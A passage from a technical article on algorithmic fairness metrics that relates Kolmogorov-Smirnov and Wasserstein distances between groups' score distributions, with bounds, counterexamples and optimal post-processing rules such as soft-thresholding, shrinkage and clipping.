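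The lemma also follows from a survey that Zhao cites for a different fact, the formula for W1 as an area. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, do not state the lemma, but they list three inequalities that lead to it. These pass through the *Lévy distance*, the smallest ε for which each CDF stays within the other after shifts of ε sideways and ε up or down, and the *Prokhorov distance*, a version of the same idea for arbitrary sets of scores. KS is at most (1 + C) times the Lévy distance, the Lévy distance is at most the Prokhorov distance, and the square of the Prokhorov distance is at most W1. Together they give

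KS ≤ (1 + C) · √W1

This bound depends on the units of the score, but KS doesn't, so we can choose the units that give the best bound. In units where the density ceiling is 1, W1 becomes C · W1 and the bound becomes 2 · √(C · W1), which is Zhao's lemma.

Later work has kept Ross's constant. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, credit the bound to Ross and generalise it. Pagès and Panloup (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*, prove a bound for any number of dimensions, and in one dimension their constant is again √2.

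A journal version of Zhao's paper appeared in 2023. Its abstract states the lower bound on error for "attribute-blind" models, which do not receive a person's group as an input. The 2021 text also had this restriction. The restriction does not affect the lemma, which concerns two distributions regardless of how a model produced them.

### From a Wasserstein limit to statistical parity

Zhao uses the lemma to derive a parity guarantee from a Wasserstein limit. If the Wp distance between the groups' predictions is at most ε for some p ≥ 1, then their KS distance is at most 2 · √(C · ε), so the model satisfies statistical parity at that level. This follows because W1 is never larger than Wp, so W1 is also at most ε, and the lemma then bounds the KS distance.

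This guarantee is weaker than Zhao's own assumptions allow. The paper assumes a density ceiling of C for both groups, so the two-sided tent applies and the level is √(C · ε), half as large. The difference matters more when we start from a target KS distance of at most κ, because Zhao's lemma requires W1 ≤ κ²/(4C), whereas W1 ≤ κ²/C is enough. A developer who relied on the lemma would have to make W1 four times smaller than necessary, and would probably lose some accuracy.

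The paper also applies the lemma to representations, the intermediate descriptions of people that a neural network computes before it makes a prediction. Suppose W1 between the groups' representations is at most ε, and the predictor's output never changes by more than ρ times the change in its input. Then W1 between the predictions is at most ρ · ε, and the lemma gives parity at level 2 · √(C · ρ · ε).

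A flatter predictor, with a smaller ρ, does not necessarily get a better guarantee, because flattening raises the density of the predictions, and C is a ceiling on that density. For example, if the representation is a single number and the predictor multiplies it by ρ, then halving ρ halves the range of the predictions and doubles their density. The product C · ρ stays the same, as it must, since rescaling predictions cannot change the KS distance.

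### Weaker conditions than a density ceiling

A real group has finitely many members, so its predictions take finitely many values and have no density. Ye and colleagues, who work with finite populations, note that bounds such as Ross's require continuous variables.

The triangle argument needs only a small correction to handle this. Suppose an interval of width h holds at most a share C · h + δ of group A, where δ is a small allowance. The gap at distance t from its peak is then at least k − δ − C · t, and the same calculation gives

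KS ≤ δ + √(2 · C · W1)

For 1,000 people with evenly spaced predictions, δ is 0.001. The allowance must be at least as large as the largest atom, so the bound is weak when both groups have large atoms.

A density can also grow without limit near some score without forming an atom. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a company squares them, the new density is 1/(2√z), which is unbounded near 0. An interval of width h still holds at most a share √h of the group. The gap therefore falls from its peak no faster than k − √t, and the area under that curve, from t = 0 to t = k², is k³/3. So

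KS ≤ (3 · W1)^(1/3)

At W1 = 0.01, this bound allows a KS distance of up to 0.31, compared with 0.2 under a density ceiling of 2. Pagès and Panloup prove general bounds of this type, where the exponent falls further below one half as the density's spikes become more severe. Gaunt and Li also extend the bound to densities with spikes, with a smaller exponent.

### Limits on W2 and W∞

Some methods, such as that of Wang and colleagues, can limit W2 or W∞ instead of W1. These distances also bound KS, and the bound gets tighter as the order p grows.

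The proof uses ranks instead of cut-offs, which amounts to turning the triangle on its side. Suppose again that only group A has a density ceiling, and that at score z its CDF equals a while group B's equals a − k. Consider the ranks u between a − k and a. In group B, people at these ranks score at least z. In group A they score at most z, and a share a − u of the group lies between the person at rank u and the score z. An interval needs a width of at least (a − u)/C to hold that many people, so the two groups' predictions at rank u differ by at least (a − u)/C. This lower bound rises from 0 at rank a to k/C at rank a − k. Integrating its p-th power over these ranks gives

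Wp^p ≥ k^(p+1) / ((p + 1) · C^p)

and therefore

KS ≤ ((p + 1) · C^p · Wp^p)^(1/(p+1))

The case where group B's CDF is higher works in the same way. With p = 1 this is the earlier bound, √(2 · C · W1). In general, the bound grows as Wp to the power p/(p + 1), so the exponent is 1/2 for W1, 2/3 for W2, and close to 1 for large p. For W∞ only the largest rank gap matters. It is at least k/C, so

KS ≤ C · W∞

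If group B's density is also at most C, the person at rank u in group B must be at least (u − a + k)/C above z. The two distances then add up to at least k/C at every rank in the interval. This removes the factor p + 1 and gives KS ≤ (C^p · Wp^p)^(1/(p+1)). The bound for W∞ does not change. The two examples that met the W1 bounds exactly also meet these bounds exactly, for every p.

In the running example, where KS is 0.286, the bounds with C = 2 are as follows:

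| Distance | Value | KS bound, ceiling on one density | KS bound, ceiling on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.100 | 0.632 | 0.447 |
| W2 | 0.115 | 0.543 | 0.376 |
| W∞ | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

If we use group B's own density of 1/0.7 instead of the common ceiling, the W∞ bound in this example is 0.2/0.7 = 2/7, which equals the true KS distance (about 29 percentage points). Someone who knew only W1 could not rule out a gap in pass rates of more than 40 percentage points.

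### From KS to W1

The opposite direction needs no density. If all predictions lie in a range of length L, the gap between the CDFs is zero outside that range, because both CDFs are 0 below it and 1 above it. Inside the range the gap is at most KS. The area is therefore at most L · KS:

W1 ≤ L · KS

Pagès and Panloup prove this for scores between 0 and 1 by a longer route, using an inequality for errors in numerical integration. The two sides are equal when every prediction is at either end of the range, as with yes/no predictions. In the running example, L is 0.7 and the bound is 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2, twice the true W1 of 0.1. The factor of two arises because the region between the CDFs is a triangle, which fills half the rectangle around it.

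A KS limit gives less control over the other Wasserstein distances. No rank gap can exceed L, so the p-th power of a gap is at most L^(p−1) times the gap itself. Averaging over ranks gives Wp^p ≤ L^(p−1) · W1, and hence

Wp ≤ L · KS^(1/p)

For W2 the bound is L · √KS. As p increases, the exponent on KS falls towards zero, leaving only the obvious limit L for W∞. This is unavoidable. Suppose everyone in both groups scores 0, except for 1% of one group, who score 1. Then KS and W1 are both 0.01, W2 is 0.1 and W∞ is 1. So no limit on KS short of exact parity restricts W∞, although a limit on W∞ does restrict KS whenever one density is bounded.

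### Predictions without a fixed range

Predictions of income or insurance claims may have no natural maximum, in which case W1 can be arbitrarily large even when the KS distance is small. Suppose two groups have the same predictions, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and we add n to the top 1/n of one group's predictions. The KS distance is 1/n, because at most that share of the group moves past any given cut-off. W1 is 1, because a share of 1/n moves a distance of n. As n increases, the KS distance goes to zero while W1 stays at 1. If we add n² instead, W1 grows without limit. Gibbs and Su give a similar example, taken from Dudley (1989), in which all the other predictions are 0.

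Both densities in this example are at most 1, so a density ceiling doesn't help, but a condition on the tails (the shares of people with extreme predictions) does. Pagès and Panloup split the area at −a and a, for some number a. Between these points, the gap is at most KS, so the area is at most 2a · KS. Beyond them, the area is at most the combined tails of the two groups.

Suppose that in each group the average of |prediction|^q is at most M, for some q above 1. By Markov's inequality, the share of a group whose predictions are more than x away from zero is then at most M/x^q. Integrating this from a upwards, for both groups, gives

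W1 ≤ 2a · KS + 2M · a^(1−q)/(q − 1)

The best choice is a = (M/KS)^(1/q), which leads to

W1 ≤ (2q/(q − 1)) · M^(1/q) · KS^(1−1/q)

Pagès and Panloup give the constant as 2M, which cannot be right in general because a change of units multiplies W1 and M by different factors. Their exponent for KS is correct and cannot be improved. If a share s of one group's predictions moves from 0 to s^(−1/q), the group's average of |prediction|^q is 1, its KS distance from a group whose predictions all stay at 0 is s, and W1 is s^(1−1/q).

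A tail condition can give a much weaker bound on W1 than a fixed range does. Suppose we measure pay in units of $100,000, the average squared prediction is at most 1 in both groups, and KS is 0.01. With q = 2 and M = 1, the formula limits W1 to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, or $40,000. If every prediction fell between $0 and $100,000, the same KS distance would limit W1 to $1,000.

Thinner tails do much better. If the average of e^(λ·|prediction|) is finite in both groups for some positive λ, extreme predictions become exponentially rare. Write K for the sum of the two averages. Splitting the area at a = log(1/KS)/λ then gives

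W1 ≤ (K · KS + 2 · KS · log(1/KS))/λ

Apart from the logarithm, W1 is again limited by a multiple of KS, as it is on a fixed range.

### What "equivalent" means

When one group's density is at most C and all predictions lie in a range of length L, the two inequalities combine into

KS²/(2C) ≤ W1 ≤ L · KS

The distances are equivalent in the sense that, along a series of models, W1 falls to zero if and only if KS does. This requires the same C and L to apply to every model. If later models pack their predictions ever more tightly, W1 can shrink while KS stays large. For example, suppose one group's scores are spread evenly over an interval of width w and the other's over the next interval of the same width. Then KS is 1 for every w, while W1 equals w, which can be arbitrarily small. The density is 1/w, so C grows as w shrinks, and C · W1 stays at 1.

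The bound on KS depends on C and W1 only through their product, which has no units. Rescaling the scores multiplies W1 and divides the density by the same factor, so the bound stays the same. Whether a W1 of 0.01 is small or large therefore depends on how closely the scores are packed.

A stricter notion, *strong equivalence*, requires each distance to be at most a fixed multiple of the other. Pagès and Panloup note that it holds between KS and the largest gap over all bands of scores, which on a single scale is between KS and twice KS. KS and W1 are not strongly equivalent. When L = 1 and C = 2, models with a KS distance of 0.05 can have a W1 anywhere from 0.000625 to 0.05, an 80-fold range if both ends are attainable. The ratio between the two limits grows as KS shrinks.

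### Converting a tolerance

Because the bound on the KS distance scales with the square root of the W1 limit, halving the guaranteed KS distance requires a W1 limit one quarter as large. The table shows the conversions for scores between 0 and 1 with a density ceiling of C = 2.

| Distance limited | KS guaranteed by a limit of 0.01, ceiling on one density | The same, ceiling on both | Limit needed for KS ≤ 0.05, ceiling on one density | The same, ceiling on both |
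|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.000625 | 0.00125 |
| W2 | 0.106 | 0.074 | 0.0032 | 0.0056 |
| W∞ | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A W1 limit of 0.01 means that the groups' scores differ by an average of at most one point on a 100-point scale. If only one group has a density ceiling, this limit still allows a gap in pass rates of 20 percentage points at some cut-off. To reduce that gap to 5 percentage points by limiting W1, a developer would have to reduce the average score difference to about a sixteenth of a point.

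Converting a KS limit to a W1 limit and back also weakens it. A KS limit of 0.05 guarantees that W1 is at most 0.05, but a W1 limit of 0.05 only guarantees that KS is at most 0.447. Anyone with a finished model can avoid this by computing both distances directly. The conversion matters when a method controls one distance during training and its developer wants to guarantee a limit on the other in advance.

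These guarantees cover the worst case, and many differences between groups are milder. Suppose one group's distribution is simply the other's, shifted by s. Then W1 equals s. The gap between the CDFs at z is the share of the group that scores between z − s and z, which is at most C · s. So

KS ≤ C · W1

There is no square root here. Shifting group A's scores by 0.01 in the running example gives a KS distance of 0.02, a tenth of the worst case for a W1 of 0.01. Shifting a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 by the same amount also gives a KS distance of about 0.02, because its peak density is almost exactly 2.

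The shift is the simplest case of a more general rule that follows from KS ≤ C · W∞. If the largest gap at any rank is at most m times the average gap, then KS is at most m · C · W1. For a shift, m is 1, and in the running example it is 2. In the example where everyone between 0.2 and 0.3 received 0.2, m is 10, because the whole difference comes from a fifth of the group, some of whom lose 0.1. The square-root bound is relevant to models that treat the groups almost identically at most ranks and very differently at a few, all close to one cut-off.

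The square-root bound on KS is looser than necessary in a well-known case from probability theory. The standardised sum of n independent coin tosses approaches a normal distribution as n grows, and Rosenberg notes that its KS and W1 distances from that distribution both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Applying the bound to W1 would only show that KS shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). For 10,000 tosses, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1. Gaunt and Li say that the bound typically gives rates that are not the best possible.

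Rounding shows the same thing for scores. Pagès and Panloup compare scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 with n equally spaced values, each at the middle of its own interval of width 1/n. KS is 1/(2n). W1 is 1/(4n), because a score is on average a quarter of an interval's width from the middle of its interval, although the paper gives 1/(2n) for both distances. With 100 values, KS is 0.005, while the conversion from W1 would allow up to 0.071. The rounded scores consist entirely of atoms, but each atom is small and the changes are spread over the whole scale, so rounding moves only a few scores across any one cut-off.

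## Constructed examples where the distances disagree

The bound on KS requires a density ceiling, and the bound on W1 requires a fixed range. One constructed pair of groups that violates a bound without its condition is enough to prove that the condition cannot be dropped. Such examples give no evidence about how often real models violate the condition.

### Everyone at 0.50, everyone at 0.51

Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.50 and everyone in group B a score of 0.51. Every Wasserstein distance between the groups, from W1 to W∞, is 0.01. KS is 1, because a cut-off between the two scores passes all of group B and nobody in group A. Shrinking the difference to 0.001 or a millionth leaves KS at 1. When both groups' score distributions have atoms, no positive limit on a Wasserstein distance, however small, guarantees that KS is below 1.

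If only one group has an atom, the inequality holds but may be useless. If group B's scores are instead spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.52, W1 is still 0.01 and KS is still 1. Group B's density is now 50, so the bound is √(2 × 50 × 0.01) = 1, which is already the largest value KS can take. Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both assume that the groups' original scores have no atoms, but that assumption does not guarantee a useful bound because it allows arbitrarily high densities.

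Training a model with a fairness penalty does not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) compare two penalties that a developer can add to a model's squared error, one on the squared W2 distance and one on total variation. They point out that moving two predictions closer together does not reduce total variation unless the predictions become equal. Their theorems assume no atoms, but with one score per group we can calculate the result directly. If the groups are equally large and the W2 penalty has weight λ, the best model reduces the difference between the scores from 0.01 to 0.01/(1 + 4λ), which is never zero, so KS stays at 1 for every λ. With the total variation penalty, the best model gives everyone 0.505 once its weight exceeds 0.000025, the squared error that merging the groups adds.

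Ye and colleagues give a bound on KS that does not require a density. It divides the Wasserstein distance by the total length of the cut-offs at which the gap between the CDFs is largest. Here both are 0.01, so the bound is 1, which is correct. But both shrink together as the scores move closer, so the bound stays at 1. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two measures are "rather similar" and suggest using the least favourable length over all possible decisions to get a fixed constant. No such constant exists if the possible decisions include ones that bring two atoms arbitrarily close together.

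### Trees, rounding and clipping

Decision trees can produce this example in practice. Suppose a tree has two leaves that predict 0.50 and 0.51, and 80% of group A but only 30% of group B falls into the lower leaf. KS is 0.5 and W1 is 0.005. Changing the predictions to 0.2 and 0.9 would raise W1 to 0.35 but leave KS the same, because KS here depends only on the share of each group in each leaf. An ensemble averages many trees, which usually gives more distinct predictions and smaller atoms. Agarwal and colleagues use tree ensembles in some of their experiments, and their algorithm also rounds every prediction down to a grid.

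Rounding creates atoms too, but it cannot raise KS, because each cut-off on a rounded score passes the same people as some cut-off on the original score. It can change W1 in either direction. Rounding to one decimal place widens the gap between 0.54 and 0.56 from 0.02 to 0.1, but turns 0.51 and 0.53 into the same score. A developer whose original scores have a density ceiling should therefore apply the inequality before rounding, and the resulting limit on KS will also hold for the rounded scores.

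The same argument applies to clipping, where a model replaces predictions below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. Clipping is also less harmful because it puts both groups' atoms at the same two values. Suppose both densities are at most C between 0 and 1, and C is at least 2. Wherever the gap between the CDFs peaks, at least half the range lies on one side of the peak, so the whole triangle from the earlier proof fits there. The bound √(2 · C · W1) therefore still holds with atoms at 0 and 1.

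### Shrinking every prediction

Because rescaling changes W1 but not KS, a model trained with a penalty on W1 can reduce the penalty by multiplying every prediction by a positive number below 1. Suppose the scores in the running example are the most accurate predictions possible, the groups are equally large, and a simple model's predictions must have the form w × score + b, with the same w and b for everyone. The scores have a variance of 1/30, so with the best choice of b, the additional squared error is (1 − w)²/30. W1 is 0.1w. With a penalty of λ · W1, the total is smallest at w = 1 − 1.5λ for λ up to 2/3, and at w = 0 for larger λ.

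| Penalty weight λ | w | W1 | KS | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.286 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.286 | 0.027 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |

At λ = 0.6, W1 has fallen by 90%, but everyone keeps their place in the ranking and KS, the largest gap in pass rates at any cut-off, is still 28.6 percentage points. KS falls only when the model gives everyone the same score. A lender who kept the old cut-off of 0.5 would see no gap at λ = 0.6, because nobody would pass. To approve as many people as before, the lender would have to lower the cut-off to 0.32, which would bring the gap back.

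At λ = 0.6, shrinking the predictions has lost the model 81% of the variance it could explain. A more flexible model has better options than shrinking. For two groups, Wang and colleagues' most accurate solution keeps the weighted average of the groups' predictions at every rank and changes only the difference between them, so it does not shrink the predictions as a whole. In Zhao's experiment on law-school records, a Wasserstein penalty reduced the average KS distance from 0.296 to 0.048. Multiplying the scores by a positive factor could not have done this.

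### A few people moved a long way

KS can also be small while W1 is arbitrarily large, but only if the predictions have no fixed range. Suppose an insurer quotes $1,000 a year to everyone except 1% of one group, whom it quotes $6,000. KS between the groups is 0.01 and W1 is $50. If the insurer quotes those customers $51,000 instead, KS is still 0.01, but W1 is $500. A KS limit of 0.01 would allow either quote, and any higher one.

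A W∞ limit would cap the extra charge at every rank, but even W∞ compares ranks rather than individuals. Suppose the scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model gives scores around 0.1 to the 1% of group B who would have scored around 0.9. Everyone between those scores moves up one percentage point in the group's ranking, so the two groups' scores now differ by 0.01 at most of the ranks in between. KS and W∞ are both 0.01 and W1 is 0.008, although some people's scores have fallen by 0.8. The model could still satisfy a strict limit on any of these distances, because they depend only on the two distributions, not on who has which score.

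### The density that has to be bounded

The density ceiling applies to the predictions, so it depends on the model, which can turn well-spread data into concentrated predictions. Zhao's assumption accounts for this by using the same constant C for the distribution of the data and the distributions that result from transforming the data.

This is a strong assumption during training, when the model is still changing. If a class of models includes every scaled-down version of each model, no finite C holds for the whole class, because halving the predictions doubles their density. Zhao's experiment used a neural network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The network's design allows all the units in the last hidden layer to output zero for some share of people, who would then get identical predictions and form an atom.

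Post-processing can be safer because it can preserve an upper bound on the groups' densities. In Wang and colleagues' solution for two groups and squared error, the slope of each adjusted quantile function is, at almost every rank, a weighted average of the slopes of the two original quantile functions. The slope of a quantile function is one divided by the density, so if neither group's original density exceeds C, neither adjusted density does either. A developer can measure C before making the adjustment.

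### Fair representations

The same care applies to Zhao's parity guarantee of 2 · √(C · ρ · ε). The guarantee holds when the representations are within a W1 distance of ε and the predictor has a slope of at most ρ. Zhao calls a predictor with a bounded slope "individually fair", following Dwork and colleagues (2012), because it gives similar predictions to similar people. C is a ceiling on the density of the predictions, and a ceiling on the density of the representations cannot replace it.

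To see why, suppose each representation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 100 cells of width 0.01. Group A's representations are spread evenly over the middle half of each odd-numbered cell, and group B's over the middle half of each even-numbered cell. Both densities are 4 where they are nonzero. Shifting group A by one cell gives group B, so W1 is 0.01 and KS is only 0.02.

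The predictor outputs 0 on the middle half of every odd cell and 0.005 on the middle half of every even cell, with straight ramps in between. Each ramp is 0.005 wide and 0.005 high, so the slope never exceeds 1. Everyone in group A gets 0 and everyone in group B gets 0.005, so KS equals 1. Using the representations' density in Zhao's formula would give 2 × √(4 × 1 × 0.01) = 0.4, which is wrong because KS is 1.

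When the representation is a single number, it would supply the missing condition to require that representations a distance d apart always get predictions at least m · d apart, for some positive m. The density of the predictions is then at most the density of the representations divided by m. Being steep everywhere is not enough, because a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1, low in the odd cells and high in the even ones, would also separate the groups completely. It gives similar predictions to people in many different cells.

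When each representation is a single number, a continuous predictor that satisfies the lower bound must be always increasing or always decreasing, and this alone is enough to protect parity. A predictor that never decreases cannot raise KS, even if it is flat in places, for the same reason that rounding cannot. KS between the predictions is then at most KS between the representations, which is controlled by the density ceiling on the representations. Neither argument extends to representations made of several numbers, as in most neural networks. Every continuous function from a plane to a line gives some distant points the same value, so no lower bound of this kind can hold over the whole plane. The developer then has to check the density of the predictions directly.

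### Adding noise

One way to guarantee a density ceiling is to add a random amount to each prediction, drawn evenly from an interval of width h. Both densities are then at most 1/h. The noise cannot increase W1, so the two-density inequality gives

KS ≤ √(W1/h)

We can improve on this. At any cut-off, the gap between the new CDFs is the average of the old gap over an interval of width h. The integral of the old gap over that interval is at most W1, so

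KS ≤ W1/h

where W1 is the distance before the noise. With h = 0.1 in the first example, group A's scores are spread from 0.45 to 0.55 and group B's from 0.46 to 0.56. KS falls from 1 to 0.1, exactly the value of this bound, while the square-root version allows 0.316. The width h must be larger than W1 for either bound to guarantee anything. The tiny amounts that Chzhen and colleagues add to break ties are far too small for this purpose.

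The noise adds h²/12 to the mean squared error, or about 0.00083 for h = 0.1. Giving everyone in the first example a score of 0.505 would add only 0.000025 and reduce the KS distance to zero. To guarantee a KS distance of at most 0.05 when W1 is 0.01, h must be 0.2, which adds 0.0033 to the error, a tenth of the variance of the scores in the running example.

Noise also makes identical applicants' scores differ by up to h. If a developer shrinks the predictions before adding noise of a fixed width, KS falls, but only because the noise increasingly determines the ranking, including within each group. The guarantee no longer holds if the lender can see the scores without the noise.

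### Dividing by the spread

If a penalty or limit applied to W1 divided by the standard deviation of all the predictions, shrinking the predictions would not help, because both quantities would fall by the same factor. This ratio is 0.55 in the running example at any scale, and 2 in the example with scores of 0.50 and 0.51. Becker and colleagues' version divides by the length of the score range, which also prevents shrinking from helping if that is the range the model actually uses. Shrinking still works if a developer divides by 1 because scores could lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

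Dividing W1 by the spread of the scores removes the units but does not limit the density, so this fix can fail when a few predictions are extreme. Suppose 1% of each group scores 0, another 1% scores 1, and the remaining 98% score 0.50 in group A and 0.51 in group B. KS is 0.98, but W1 is only 0.0098. The range is 1, so dividing by it leaves W1 unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation gives about 0.14, a quarter of the value in the running example, where KS is much smaller.

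Becker and colleagues' other measure, the W1 distance between population ranks, does limit the density. If ties are broken at random, population ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A group that makes up a share p of the population can then have a density of at most 1/p, since it cannot contain more people in an interval of ranks than the population does. With two groups, putting these ceilings into the earlier bound for unequal densities gives W1 ≥ (KS²/2) · (p_A + p_B). The shares add up to 1, so

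KS ≤ √(2 · W1 of the ranks)

This needs no assumption about the model. In the example with extreme predictions, the W1 distance between the ranks is 0.48 and the bound is 0.98, which equals the KS distance. The bound still contains a square root, so guaranteeing a KS distance of at most 0.05 requires a W1 distance between the ranks of at most 0.00125. Converting predictions to ranks also removes the amounts, so this repair is unsuitable for salaries or prices.

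### Reporting both distances

For a finished model, the simplest fix is to compute both distances. Their ratio, W1/KS, is also useful: if a model shifts the scores of some share of a group by the same amount in the same direction, and nobody else's scores lie in between, the ratio equals that amount.

| Example | KS | W1 | W1/KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.50 or 0.51 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Running example | 0.286 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
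| Running example, shrunk to a tenth | 0.286 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| 1% quoted $5,000 more | 0.01 | $50 | $5,000 |
| 1% quoted $50,000 more | 0.01 | $500 | $50,000 |

The first and third rows have the same W1, so an auditor who saw only W1 could not tell them apart. The same is true of the last two rows and KS. Reporting both distances would expose a model that had met its W1 target by shrinking its predictions, because W1 would have fallen while KS stayed the same. But reporting them does not control either distance during training.

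## The most accurate predictor under a Wasserstein limit

A developer can control a Wasserstein distance by post-processing a trained model, which means adjusting its predictions afterwards. For squared error, we know which adjustment loses the least accuracy. It starts from the best unrestricted model, which predicts the average outcome among people with the same features and group. Any other predictor based on the same information has a mean squared error equal to that model's plus the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions. The best fair predictor is therefore the one that makes this average squared difference smallest.

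### Exact parity

Chzhen and colleagues solved this problem for exact parity when the model may use a person's group. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently reached a similar result in the same year.

Under exact parity, all groups share one prediction distribution, with some quantile function Q. In each group, the old and new predictions form a pairing of the group's original distribution with the shared one, so the average squared change is at least the squared W2 distance between them. Giving each person the value of Q at their old rank achieves this minimum. If p_s is group s's share of the population, the total change is then

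Σ p_s ∫ (Q_s(u) − Q(u))² du

We can minimise this one rank at a time. The number closest to several others in weighted squared distance is their weighted average, so the best choice is

Q(u) = Σ p_s Q_s(u)

This shared distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter. A person in group s whose original prediction was y now receives

Σ p_t Q_t(F_s(y)), summed over all groups t

F_s(y) is the person's rank in their own group, and the sum averages the predictions at that rank across groups. In the running example with equally large groups, someone in group A with a score of 0.25 is at rank 0.5. The person at that rank in group B has a score of 0.35, so both now get 0.30. Everyone at rank u gets 0.6u. The formula requires distributions without atoms, because people with tied predictions have no unique rank.

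Chzhen and colleagues also ask what parity would cost an employer. Suppose group A is a quarter of the population, and the median salaries are $25,000 in group A and $35,000 in group B. Parity moves both medians to $32,500, so hiring one median candidate from each group costs $65,000 instead of $60,000. But an employer who hires one from group A and three from group B, matching the population, pays $130,000 either way. The adjustment preserves the population-weighted average salary at every rank, so the total changes only if the workforce has a different mix from the population.

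### What exact parity costs

With two groups, each prediction in group A moves by p_B times the original gap at its rank, and each prediction in group B moves by p_A times that gap. The added mean squared error is therefore

p_A p_B² W2² + p_B p_A² W2² = p_A p_B W2²

In the running example, this is 0.25 × 0.0133, or 0.0033, a tenth of the variance of the original scores.

Zhao's lower bound for average absolute error has a version for every p ≥ 1. If we measure a group's error by averaging the p-th powers of its absolute errors and taking the p-th root, the two groups' errors under exact parity add up to at least the Wp distance between their outcome distributions. When the original model makes no errors, the barycenter solution meets this bound exactly for p = 2. Group A's root-mean-square error is then p_B · W2 and group B's is p_A · W2, which add up to W2.

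Zhao also shows that the error over the whole population is at least the smaller group's share times Wp. For squared error, this bound can be far too low. With a 90–10 split it is 0.1 · W2, but the smallest achievable root-mean-square error is √(0.9 × 0.1) · W2, or 0.3 · W2. The minority's error is then nine times the majority's, because the weighted average lies close to the majority's predictions. Zhao recommends weighting both groups equally in training. With squared error, this puts the shared distribution halfway between the groups and makes their errors equal.

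A further bound covers noisy outcomes and a positive tolerance. Each group has an unavoidable error, which is the lowest any model could achieve. The amounts by which the groups' errors exceed this minimum add up to at least the Wp distance between the groups' best unrestricted predictions, minus ε, minus twice the sum of the unavoidable errors. The last term can make the bound useless. In the running example W2 is 0.115, so unavoidable errors of 0.03 in each group push the bound below zero, even with ε = 0. The barycenter formula doesn't have this weakness, because noise adds the same amount to every predictor's squared error.

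### Splitting the curves into an average and a gap

Wang and colleagues solve the problem for two groups and a positive tolerance. They first show that we can again work with quantile functions, because sorting each group's new predictions into the order of the old ones never increases the error or the distance between the groups. They then describe the two curves by their weighted average and their gap:

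M(u) = p_A Q_A(u) + p_B Q_B(u)

D(u) = Q_B(u) − Q_A(u)

These determine the original curves, since Q_A = M − p_B D and Q_B = M + p_A D. If M₀ and D₀ belong to the original model and M and D to the adjusted one, expanding the squares gives an added error of

∫ (M − M₀)² du + p_A p_B ∫ (D − D₀)² du

The products of the two differences cancel. A Wasserstein limit restricts only D, so moving M away from M₀ would add error without helping to meet the limit. The best solution therefore has M = M₀ and the permitted D closest to D₀ in squared distance.

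Each of the three distances leads to a different rule:

| Limit of ε on | New gap at rank u | Name |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | D₀(u) moved towards zero by λ, or zero if it is smaller than λ | Soft-thresholding |
| W2 | D₀(u) × ε / (original W2) | Uniform shrinkage |
| W∞ | D₀(u), cut off at ε and −ε | Clipping |

If the original model already meets the limit, it is left unchanged. Otherwise, comparing ranks shows how much to reduce the gap at each one. A small reduction lowers W1 by the same amount at any rank, but each further reduction at the same rank adds more squared error than the last. The most accurate predictor therefore reduces every gap by the same amount λ, or to zero if the gap is smaller than λ. For squared W2, the benefit of a small reduction is proportional to the size of the gap, so the best reductions are also proportional to the gaps. For W∞, each gap above ε is reduced to ε,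 and the rest stay the same.

Under a W2 limit, the added error is p_A p_B (original W2 − ε)². Halving the distance therefore adds a quarter of the error that exact parity would add. The error rises fastest as the distance nears zero, as it also does in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

### The same W1, different KS distances

Suppose the developer of the running example wants to halve W1, from 0.1 to 0.05. The original gap is 0.2u. After soft-thresholding, it is 0.2u − λ at ranks above λ/0.2 and zero below. The area under this new gap is a triangle, so

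(0.2 − λ)² / 0.4 = 0.05

which gives λ = 0.0586. Everyone below rank 0.293 gets 0.6u, whichever group they belong to. Above that rank, group A's predictions rise by 0.0293 and group B's fall by 0.0293. Group A's highest score is now 0.529, and 79.8% of group B score at or below it, so the KS distance is 0.202.

Multiplying every gap by one half also gives a W1 of 0.05. Group A's scores then run from 0 to 0.55 and group B's from 0 to 0.65, so KS is 1 − 0.55/0.65, or 0.154. Clipping the gaps at 0.0586, which happens to equal λ, gives the same W1.

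| Adjustment | Added squared error | W1 | W2 | W∞ | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
| Soft-thresholding | 0.00069 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.141 | 0.202 |
| Uniform shrinkage | 0.00083 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.100 | 0.154 |
| Clipping | 0.00118 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.098 |
| Exact parity | 0.00333 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Soft-thresholding is the most accurate way to reach a W1 of 0.05, but it leaves twice the KS distance that clipping does. It closes small gaps completely but reduces the largest only from 0.2 to 0.141. In this example, the largest difference in pass rates is at the top of group A's scores, where the rank gaps are also largest, so clipping reduces it most. The methods could rank differently on KS distance if predictions were most crowded at ranks with small gaps.

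### Why the density ceiling survives

As mentioned earlier, these solutions keep the density ceiling that links a Wasserstein limit to the KS distance. The formulas show why. At a given rank, let a and b be the slopes of the original quantile functions of groups A and B. The original gap has slope b − a, and the adjusted gap has slope k(b − a) for some k between 0 and 1. Under uniform shrinkage, k is the shrinkage factor. Under soft-thresholding, k is 0 where the rule closes the gap and 1 elsewhere. Under clipping, k is 0 where the rule cuts the gap off and 1 elsewhere. The adjusted slopes are

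group A: (p_A + p_B k) · a + p_B (1 − k) · b

group B: p_A (1 − k) · a + (p_B + p_A k) · b

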